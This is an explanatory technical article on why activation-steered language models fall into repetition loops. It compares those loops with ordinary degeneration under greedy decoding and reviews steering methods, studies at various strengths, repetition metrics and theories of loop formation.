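# Repetition loops in steered language models and their relation to neural text degeneration

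## How language models generate text, how steering changes it, and what a loop is

Neural text degeneration is the tendency of language models to produce bland, incoherent or endlessly repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) documented it in GPT-2, an early large model from OpenAI, and found it worst in the text to which the model assigns the highest probability, even though one might expect that text to be the best written. The most conspicuous form of degeneration is the repetition loop, in which the same words repeat back to back until the software cuts the output off.

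Similar loops occur in activation steering, a technique that changes a model's output by adding a vector to its internal activations while it generates text. A moderately sized vector can make answers more flattering or turn them towards a chosen subject. A larger one makes the text less coherent, an effect known as over-steering, and the output often starts to repeat.

Loops in steered and unsteered models can look alike, as two invented examples show. An unsteered model that always picks the most probable next word continues an article about a harbour: "The lighthouse stands at the northern end of the harbour. The lighthouse stands at the northern end of the harbour. The lighthouse stands…" A model steered with a strong vector for bridges answers a request for a soup recipe: "Begin by heating the bridge over the bridge bridge bridge bridge…" The outputs alone don't show whether the two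 loops have the same cause. This matters in practice because a remedy designed for ordinary loops may not address whatever is peculiar to steered ones.

### From scores to words

Language models read and write tokens: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, the context, and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ for the temperature, a setting that the user chooses,

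$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

A decoding rule then selects one token, and the software appends it to the context and runs the model again. Every token the model generates therefore becomes part of the input for the next one. Ordinary loops could not continue without this feedback.

If a model chooses among three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at temperature 1, and 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002 at temperature 0.5. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is, and here it falls from 0.76 bits to 0.15. Low entropy means the model is nearly certain of the next token.

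Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same continuation. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. It then rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws a token at random from the set. With p at 0.9, the example above leaves two candidates at temperature 1 but only one at temperature 0.5, so the draw at the lower temperature has only one possible outcome. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call a position in a loop locked when the sampling rule leaves the loop's next token as the only candidate. They also point out that the transformers library applies temperature before it cuts the list of candidates, whereas llama.cpp by default cuts first, so lowering the temperature there does not shorten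 the list.

The decoding rule strongly affects how often loops appear. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, gave an unsteered Llama model 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles and generated 200 tokens from each. Repeated segments made up most of the text in 26.6% of the greedy outputs, compared with 5.9% of the outputs from top-p sampling at 0.9. A steering experiment that uses greedy decoding therefore starts with a much higher rate of loops than one that uses sampling, before any vector is added.

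### Inside the network

Between the context and the logits lies a stack of layers. At each token position the network maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, slightly simplified, one layer performs two updates:

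$$h' = h + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

ATTN stands for the attention heads, the only components that carry information from one token position to another. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones, weights them by how well they match, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position's stream. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next.

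FFN is the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own contribution to the stream.

LN is layer normalisation. It rescales the vector to a standard length before each component uses it, and again before the network converts the final stream into logits. Each component's input therefore depends almost entirely on the stream's direction, not its length. When steering adds a very large vector to the stream, rescaling shrinks what was there before to a small part of the result.

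### Adding a vector to the stream

The steering rule itself is one line:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Later layers only add to the stream, so $\alpha v$ stays in it until the final normalisation, along with whatever those layers compute in response.

One way to obtain $v$ is to compare activations on contrasting texts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and appended to each either the answer letter that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, or the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at that letter and averaged the differences over the whole set $\mathcal{D}$ of questions:

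$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left[a(\text{question},\, \text{answer}^{+}) - a(\text{question},\, \text{answer}^{-})\right]$$

The two members of a pair differ in a single token, so subtracting their activations largely removes the subject of the question and leaves the behaviour. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). An older method, Activation Addition, uses only one pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues argue that hundreds of varied pairs give a less noisy vector.

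The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rebuilds a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 features active per token on average. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its direction can serve as $v$.

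CAA starts from a behaviour researchers have chosen, while an SAE produces directions that people label afterwards, usually from the texts that activate them most. These labels can be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Amplifying it cut the share of answers containing a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4% and introduced musings on contemplation instead. So when a steered model loops on words that seem unrelated to the target concept, the steering vector may still be the cause.

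Researchers also have to choose which layer and token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Activation Addition as steering a single position. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added theirs throughout the prompt as well. This difference matters for studying loops because a vector added at one early position can affect later tokens only through attention. Adding it at every position changes the computation for each new token directly, and also changes the information that attention heads retrieve from earlier tokens.

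Values of $\alpha$ from different studies can't be compared directly, because the length of the residual stream varies between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured its average length at the steered layer as about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector of length 10 is more than a quarter of the stream's length in the Llama model but under one per cent in the Qwen model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) deals with this by reporting the size of the addition relative to the typical length of the stream at that layer, which is more useful for judging whether strong steering overwhelms the context.

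### What counts as a loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give the definition that fits the ordinary use of the word. A sequence of tokens $w_t$ is in a loop with cycle length $n$ if there is some step $T$ such that

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \geq T$$

The text before step $T$ can be anything. If the equation holds for $n$, it also holds for $2n$ and $3n$, so the cycle length is best defined as the smallest $n$ for which it holds. Real outputs are finite, so a researcher can only check that the pattern held until generation stopped.

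Several kinds of bad output look like loops to a casual reader, but not all of them satisfy the equation. The examples below are invented.

| Form | What recurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token loop | One token, so n = 1 | bridge bridge bridge bridge |
| Phrase loop | A sequence of two or more tokens, back to back | over the bridge and over the bridge and over the bridge and |
| Phrase recycling | The same phrases in grammatical text, without an exact cycle | The bridge invites us to reflect. To reflect is to cross, and the bridge invites us to cross. |
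| Topic fixation | A subject, in varied wording | Simmer the tomatoes until they match the towers at sunset, then serve with a view of the bay. |

Topic fixation is often the intended result of steering. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude online that wrote fluently but brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers whatever the question. Phrase recycling is harder to classify and easy to miss. In the Qwen experiment with the disclaimer feature, most of the contemplative answers drifted into it, but a standard detector of degenerate text flagged none of them.

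Cycle length is evidence about what causes a loop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, found that greedy decoding mostly repeats entire sentences. In one of their outputs, a model repeats a sentence about the location of a lunar crater, word for word, for as long as it is allowed to run. Mahaut and Franzon studied Pythia, a family of openly available research models, and found cycles averaging about 25 tokens in the two larger models they tested. Over-steered models often repeat one word instead. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters and no steering, also tended towards very short cycles, so these may simply be what a weak or damaged model produces, rather than a sign that loops in steered models have a separate cause. Mahaut and Franzon kept only cycles longer than one token, so their detailed findings about mechanism do not cover single-token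 loops.

### Three candidate answers

What starts a loop, what sustains it and what prevents the model from leaving it are separate questions. Lee and colleagues make part of the separation precise. Let $R$ be the probability that generation enters a repetitive region within the length of the text, $\bar\rho$ the highest probability of staying there for one more step, and $\ell$ the number of steps needed for repetition to dominate the output. Then

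$$P(\text{degenerate output}) \leq R \cdot \bar\rho^{\,\ell}$$

The probability that a model enters a loop and stays in it is the probability of entering multiplied by the probability of staying at each later step. Over 100 steps, a staying probability of 0.99 per step multiplies to 0.37, and 0.95 multiplies to 0.006. Entering a loop can still depend on only a few tokens. When Lee and colleagues replaced just the first two tokens of each loop with other likely candidates and let the model continue, the share of degenerate greedy outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

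Chen and Wang study when a model can escape a loop that has already started. The model may still assign some probability to leaving the loop while top-p sampling discards every token that would do so. The decoding rule then prevents escape, even if something inside the network made the loop so probable in the first place. Steering does not necessarily prevent recovery either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) observed Llama-3.3-70B stopping mid-answer, remarking that something was wrong and returning to the question with the steering vector still active. This happened at a rate of only 3.8%, and the text it recovered from was off-topic rather than looped.

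Identical output does not imply an identical cause. Mahaut and Franzon built pairs of prompts that led a model to repeat exactly the same text. In each pair, one prompt was ordinary prose after which the model began looping on its own, and the other already contained the repeated sequence twice. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, two attention heads supported repetition in both settings, but others did so strongly in only one. The method identifies which tokens each head promotes without switching any head off, so it cannot show that a given head is necessary, but the difference is still good reason not to assume a shared mechanism.

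Applied to steering, these distinctions leave three candidate answers.

Steering may trigger the same kind of loop that occurs in unsteered models. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives a version of this explanation for its use of a repetition penalty, saying that steering suppresses the likely continuations and the model falls back on repeating itself. Self-reinforcement, the rise in a sequence's probability as its copies accumulate, would then keep the repetition going. If this is right, the meaning of the vector should matter little, and a random vector of the same size should cause loops about as readily. Loops should also continue after the steering stops.

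Alternatively, steering may cause loops through its own mechanism. The vector would raise the probability of the same few tokens at every step, whatever the context contains, so the model would repeat them without copying earlier text. If so, the looped word should be one the vector promotes, deleting its earlier copies from the context should not affect the loop, and the loop should end when steering stops.

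The remaining possibility is that the vector starts the loop by producing the first few copies directly, and the mechanism behind ordinary loops then sustains it. The repeated words would reflect the vector, as they would if steering had its own mechanism. But disabling the heads that copy earlier text should weaken the loop, and with enough copies in the context, the loop should continue after the vector is removed. The mechanism could also depend on the vector's strength. The same vector might only tip the model into a loop when it is half as long as the residual stream, but determine every token when it is several times as long.

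## What over-steered models write and how repetition is measured

Weak steering often has no visible effect. As the strength rises past some threshold, the target concept appears, and not far beyond that the text breaks down into loops or fragments. These thresholds depend on the model, the vector and even the prompt, so a good strength is hard to choose in advance.

### Fixation, then gibberish

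Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's bridge-fixated model from May 2024, is the best-known case of strong steering without loops. It stayed online for 24 hours and sometimes answered as if it were the bridge itself. Anthropic clamped the bridge feature at a fixed value instead of adding a fixed vector. With $f$ for the feature's current activation and $c$ for the value it should have, clamping changes the stream by

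$$h \leftarrow h + (c - f)\,v$$

If the model has just written about the bridge, the feature may already be at 5. Adding 10 would raise it to 15, whereas clamping it at 10 raises it by only 5. Clamping therefore keeps the model's own mentions of the bridge from adding to the steering.

A later attempt to reproduce the effect steered an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with an Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of 32. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at strength 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the tower at strength 11 but showed no obvious sign of it at 8, so no single strength worked for both prompts.

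In a sweep over 50 prompts, the threshold was about half the typical length of the residual stream in that layer. Well above that threshold, the outputs became runs such as "E E E E E", and references to the tower became rarer again. "E" is probably the first token of "Eiffel". If so, the vector was still promoting the start of the name, but the model no longer completed it, even though the rest of a half-written word is among the easiest things to predict from context.

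Even the best steering strength was a poor compromise. Across 400 prompts, 27% of the three-word sequences in an average answer were repeats. A judge model rated fluency at 0.78 out of 2, compared with 1.55 for an unsteered model prompted to mention the tower.

It isn't clear why Claude tolerated much stronger steering. Anthropic reported strengths of 5 to 10 times the feature's highest recorded activation, while the best value for the Llama model was about twice that maximum, and anything above four times almost always produced gibberish. Clamping alone does not seem to explain the difference, because in the Llama model it produced more references to the tower but did not improve fluency. Model size may matter more than clamping.

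The Llama sweep sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding cannot explain these loops. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in an art installation, where Llama 3.2 3B continued a sea story from its own earlier output. The installation sampled at temperature 0.8 with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, but one passage still ended in a long run of the word "sailors".

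Their project also shows why such observations need an unsteered baseline. A judge model classed 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering and 50% without steering. Its categories included drifting away from the story as well as incoherence, and a model that continues its own text for hundreds of passages often degenerates in these ways without steering. However, incoherent text, the category that contains the loops, was most common under ordinary steering.

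### Summaries at eleven strengths

Summarisation is a more controlled test, because the source text determines what the output should contain. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered summaries of messenger dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. The study used 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and built CAA vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Negative strengths push the text the opposite way, for example towards gloomier or more complicated language.

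The study measured repetition with distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences. A text that never repeats a pair scores 1, and the word "bridge" written a hundred times scores 0.01. GPT-5 mini, a language model, also rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and faithfulness to the article. The steered property was evidently readability, since its ratings for simplicity rise from 0.02 at strength −5 to 0.94 at 1.5.

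| Strength | Distinct-2 | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Between strengths 1 and 2, fluency halves and distinct-2 drops by 0.31. Raising the strength from 2 to 5 lowers distinct-2 by only another 0.09. Even at 5, the average is far above the 0.01 of a pure single-word loop, so either only some of the summaries loop or most of them mix repetition with other broken text. Simpler language, rather than degeneration, can explain the small drop at 0.5, because it uses a smaller vocabulary and so repeats words more often. The judge found these summaries as fluent as the unsteered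 ones.

Braun and colleagues saw invented facts in the outputs before they saw loops. A model steered towards positive sentiment would add good news that the article did not contain. They counted contradictions by hand in 25 summaries per setting. With the sentiment vector, the count for Llama 1B rose from 4 without steering to 10 at strength −1.5 and 9 at strength 1.5. For Llama 8B, it rose from 1 to 3 and 4 at the same strengths. The samples are small, but they suggest that a steered model becomes less faithful to the source text while its sentences are still grammatical.

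At higher strengths the models repeated words strongly associated with the steering direction, most extremely for toxicity. Text quality fell sharply above strength 1, but Llama 8B wrote almost nothing toxic below strength 2, and by then its output was often a loop of swear words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they say prevents coherent toxic text until the vector is strong enough to override it. However, their vectors are raw differences between activations, so their lengths can differ. The same strength may shift the activations further for toxicity than for sentiment, which would produce a similar pattern even if safety training played no part.

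In one set of samples, the repeated words do not always match the concept. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 1B away from toxicity, a summary of an article on energy bills turned into strings of praise joined by "and the". In the most extreme sample, the model wrote almost nothing but "and", a word with no particular connection to politeness. The vector may happen to promote that word, or a badly disrupted model may default to very common words. It is not possible to tell which from the text alone.

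Prompting had almost no effect on quality, but it gave weaker control than steering in small models. In Llama 1B, a prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering reached 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, but quality was already suffering at strength 2. In larger models the two methods were about equally strong. They also worked well together. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B needed a steering strength of only 0.5 to shift sentiment as much as a strength of about 1.5 did alone. When prompted for toxic summaries, Llama 3B wrote them at moderate steering strengths without breaking down completely, so toxic content does not by itself force a loop. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that made smaller ones incoherent, which fits the difference between Claude and the Eiffel Tower model.

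### Repetition collapse and truncation collapse

*Beyond Multiple Choice* treats loops as one of several side effects. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies the failures themselves. It examines open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steered with CAA towards and away from seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment. It sorts the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, in which the text breaks off, and sets a quantitative criterion for each. Collapse began abruptly. Vulnerability to it differed between behaviours and between the two directions of the same behaviour, so steering strength alone does not predict whether an output collapses.

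*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) measured this asymmetry in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, while testing defences against sycophancy. At steering strengths between −2.5 and 2.5, less than 20% of the model's output was degenerate. At 6 the figure was between 17.6% and 25.6%, depending on the defence, and at −6 it was between 25.2% and 57.2%. From 20 upwards the model failed completely. Mistral also failed at extreme positive strengths, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable over a wider range. Defences that drop or rewrite an assistant's stored memories change the text the model reads, so the spread at −6 suggests that context still affected the chance of collapse at that strength.

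*How Far Can You Steer?* compares answers to the same prompt under negative, zero and positive steering. In 12 of 288 such sets, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with steering against refusal and five with steering towards hallucination. An unfinished answer is not necessarily a loop, but a general effect of steering strength is hard to square with cases that appear in only two steering directions of one model.

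Truncation and repetition may share a cause. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to reason at greater or lesser length. Steering for length made the answers gradually longer until they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens and then collapsed. Steering for brevity shortened them by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the outputs abruptly became empty. An empty output means that the model generated the end-of-text token first. If a steering vector makes the same word the most probable token at every step, that word repeats for as long as generation runs. If it makes the end-of-text token the most probable, generation stops immediately. Neither study tests this explanation.

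*Generation Collapse* also found that steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced collapse and kept most of the intended effect. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) fixed the share of tokens they could steer and varied which ones they chose. Of the methods they compared, steering the tokens least aligned with the target changed behaviour the most and preserved fluency best. They argue that many tokens already fit the target, so steering those shifts the residual stream for little gain.

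Steering only the early tokens did less damage than steering throughout the answer. This could mean that loops need continued steering to sustain them, because if the vector only had to trigger repetition, early steering might be expected to do much of the same damage. But loops may also tend to begin late in an answer, after early steering has stopped.

### The last layer

Where a vector enters the network also matters. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, mapped repetition across layers and strengths for a behaviour that is easy to check: the language of the answer. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B he found the direction that best separates English from Chinese, or English from Spanish, and pushed the stream along it:

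$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

Here $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along it. A strength of 1 therefore moves the stream by the average gap between, for example, English and Chinese sentences. The experiments covered more than 1.26 million outputs at strengths up to 30.

In Qwen, steering English prompts towards Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24, where displacements of roughly 10% to 40% of the residual stream's norm gave fluent Chinese. Llama responded over a broader range of early and middle layers. The final layer was the most fragile in both models. Steering there switched the language at almost any strength, but the outputs consistently collapsed into repetition as the strength grew.

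Steering the final layer does not cause loops by itself, but layers differ in how much strength they can take before the output loops. At a strength of 0.5 in Qwen's layer 24, 98.1% of the characters were Chinese and the repetition rate was only 0.036. Layer 17 gave similar figures at strength 3, with 94.9% Chinese characters and a repetition rate of 0.043.

The structure of the network suggests a reason. A vector added in a middle layer passes through later layers, which can transform it and combine it with information from the context. A vector added after the last layer goes straight to the final normalisation and the logits, where it favours the same tokens at every step. This would make a loop easy to start even without attention heads copying earlier text. But the earlier layers still process the growing text, so they may add to the repetition once the context contains several copies.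 Srivastav's maps record how much the outputs repeat, so they cannot separate these contributions.

His experiment also shows that a loop can count as a success, since a single Chinese character repeated to the end of the output would score a perfect Chinese ratio. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety judges can likewise classify repeated words or strings of punctuation as successful steering. A study that reports only whether the target behaviour appeared may therefore score some of its worst outputs highly.

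### Counting repetition

Most measures of repetition work with n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives a typical definition. If a text contains $M$ overlapping four-grams, of which $U$ are different, its repetition fraction is

$$1 - \frac{U}{M}$$

The paper flags a text when it has at least eight four-grams and a fraction of 0.5 or more. Consider this invented output of 16 words:

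> Begin by heating the bridge over the bridge bridge bridge bridge bridge bridge bridge bridge bridge

It contains 13 four-grams. The last six are identical and the other seven are all different, so $U = 8$ and the fraction is $1 - 8/13 = 0.38$. The text falls below the threshold even though more than half of it is a loop. Three more copies of "bridge" would raise the fraction to 0.5. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a loop that begins shortly before the text ends.

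The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, here 6/16, or 0.38. The ratio also falls as ordinary prose gets longer, because words such as "the" recur, so comparisons only make sense between texts of similar length. A word-loop detector looks for one word repeated several times in a row, and it easily catches the run of nine here.

The table compares this text with "over the bridge and" written four times, and with the examples of phrase recycling and topic fixation from the previous section.

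| Text | Repeated four-grams | Distinct-2 | Type-token ratio | Longest run of one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word loop ("Begin by heating…") | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 9 |
| Phrase loop ("over the bridge and…") | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Phrase recycling ("The bridge invites us…") | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Topic fixation ("Simmer the tomatoes…") | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |

The word-loop detector misses the phrase loop, which scores highest on the four-gram count. Neither measure detects phrase recycling at the usual thresholds. None of the measures detects topic fixation. That is correct if the aim is to find loops, but not if it is to find every unwanted effect of steering.

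Perplexity measures something else, namely how surprising a text is to a language model. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_t$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

Suppose each word of the soup recipe is one token, and the scoring model gives the first eight words a probability of 0.01 each and the last eight, once the loop is established, 0.9 each. The perplexity is then 10.5, about the same as for prose in which every word has a probability of 0.1. If the loop continues to 100 words, perplexity falls to 1.6. Judged by perplexity, a long loop can therefore look more fluent than good writing, while disordered fragments have high perplexity. Perplexity is most useful alongside a count of repetition.

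N-gram repetition counts can miss some failures. *ECHO* (2026) found several in models that had collapsed after training on human preferences, not steering. Some outputs kept changing on the surface but stayed within the same kind of continuation, such as endless computer code. Others cycled through a family of related words, none of which dominated. Under steering, word diversity can similarly fall to a third of its normal level without standard detectors reporting degeneration. *ECHO* also describes a more diffuse decline in quality that left no repeated patterns to count but became visible when the original model scored the likelihood of the text.

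Standard benchmarks are even less suited to finding loops. Each answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, is a single letter, so it cannot contain a loop. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they steered only the last token position, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered all positions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) likewise found that MMLU scores barely moved in steered Llama 3.1 8B, and that a test of instruction following did not detect the early loss of coherence. Perplexity tracked that loss much better. Panickssery and colleagues found that CAA reduces a model's capability only slightly, but the model could still loop often in longer answers.

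Bhandari and Wade's own criterion comes closer to the definition of a loop. They count an output as a failure if it does not end within 2,048 tokens, repeats the same n-gram several times in a row, or is more than half repetition. Testing for consecutive copies separates loops from phrase recycling. Also recording the length of the copied sequence would give the cycle length, which a repetition fraction does not measure.

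A limit on output length can bias any of these measures. Braun and colleagues capped their dialogue summaries at 50 tokens. A 25-token cycle, the average in the larger unsteered Pythia models, fits only twice within that limit, while a single token fits 50 times. Steering experiments with short outputs will therefore readily detect single-word loops but miss many sentence-length ones, which exaggerates the difference between steered and ordinary loops.

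## Why ordinary decoding falls into repetition

Unsteered language models often loop under greedy decoding. To measure how often, Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The perplexities in the table use GPT-2's own probabilities.

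| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search keeps several partial texts, 16 in this case, and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Its output has a typical token probability of 0.68, compared with about 0.08 for human text, which has a perplexity of 12.38. A more thorough search for probable text would move even further from human writing, so beam search's failure to find the most probable texts doesn't explain why it loops.

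Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is a property of human communication, because people avoid stating the obvious and so regularly use words that are hard to predict. Greedy decoding always selects the most predictable word. This adds little new material to the text, so phrases already in the context remain among the most likely continuations.

An established loop lowers the perplexity of the whole passage, so the low perplexity of greedy text doesn't show that the model was confident when the loop began. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how loops start.

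### Many words with the same successor

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) attributes loops to the structure of language. It begins with a Markov model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. The invented example below has five words and a stop symbol. Each row gives the probabilities of what comes next.

| Current word | the | harbour | town | of | in | stop |
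|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| harbour | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| town | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| of | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Column total** | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Under greedy decoding, "the" leads to "harbour", "harbour" to "of", and "of" back to "the". "Town" leads to "in", and "in" to "the", so every starting point ends in "the harbour of the harbour of…". Any greedy Markov model must either stop or loop. This model has only five words, so one of them has to recur within five steps, and the same words then follow it again.

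Random sampling can leave the loop at every step. Starting from "the", it produces "harbour of the" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, and does so twice in a row with probability 0.04.

A word's inflow is the total of its column. "The" has more than twice the inflow of any other word, because both prepositions usually lead to it. Fu and colleagues argue that high-inflow words cause loops, since generation soon returns to them from almost any word.

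To measure the risk, they take the table without its stop column as a matrix $B$. The diagonal of $B^k$ gives the probability of returning to each word after $k$ steps. A repeated loop returns twice, and the diagonal of $B^{2k}$ is an upper bound on the probability of doing so. With $m$ for the average number of possible successors per word, they add up the diagonals for loops of every length and scale them by the number of possible routes:

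$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k}$$

In the example, $m$ is 2.8 and $R$ is about 0.25. Greedy decoding turns the largest entry in each row into 1 and the others into 0. This lowers $m$ to 1, and the sum grows by 3 whenever $k$ is a multiple of 3, so $R$ is infinite. Fu and colleagues also infer that discarding improbable tokens makes repetition slightly more likely at a fixed temperature. The GPT-2 figures are consistent with this, with 0.36% of passages looping under top-p sampling and 0.22% under sampling from all tokens, but the difference is only a few passages.

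The argument that high inflow causes repetition is weaker than the argument that greedy decoding does. High inflow raises an upper bound on $R$, so repetition can increase but doesn't have to. The extension to real language models also assumes that context changes the transition table only by small random amounts, with a variance below one divided by the vocabulary size. For the vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens used in the experiments, that means a standard deviation below 0.01, but in a real model, earlier text can move a word's probability from near zero to near one.

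Reducing inflow made the text from a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles less repetitive. Merging high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens gave a repetition score of 0.156, compared with 0.191 to 0.195 for top-p sampling, when both methods were tuned to make the text about as predictable as human writing. Greedy decoding scored 0.733 and unrestricted sampling 0.092.

### Repetition in the training text

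*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason why this merging helps, which is that it also removes repetition from the training data. Merging all high-inflow pairs in Wikipedia text lowered the share of repeated two-word sequences in greedy output from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a sentence, about a quarter as many words, lowered it to 43.62%. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.41%.

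For their main evidence, they sorted each of five datasets by repetition, divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text, containing more than ten times as much repetition as their training data.

The correlation could have other causes, so Li and colleagues also intervened during training. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated word sequences from the attention heads, so the model has to predict the next word without them. On Wikipedia text, this cut repetition in greedy output from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens cut it only to 38.33%.

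The model also became worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 21.98 to 28.26, so repetition in the context evidently helps prediction. It helps most with words tied to the text's subject. When Li and colleagues hid an earlier mention of such a word from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of the next mention fell noticeably. Hiding earlier copies of grammatical words made little difference. An article about a lighthouse will mention the lighthouse again, so a model that learns to expect this can predict the article better.

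Larger models and later training stages don't eliminate repetition. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated heavily. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered its repetition score from 47.79% to 15.08%, while fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text raised it to 54.10%. The datasets also differ in style and length, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole difference.

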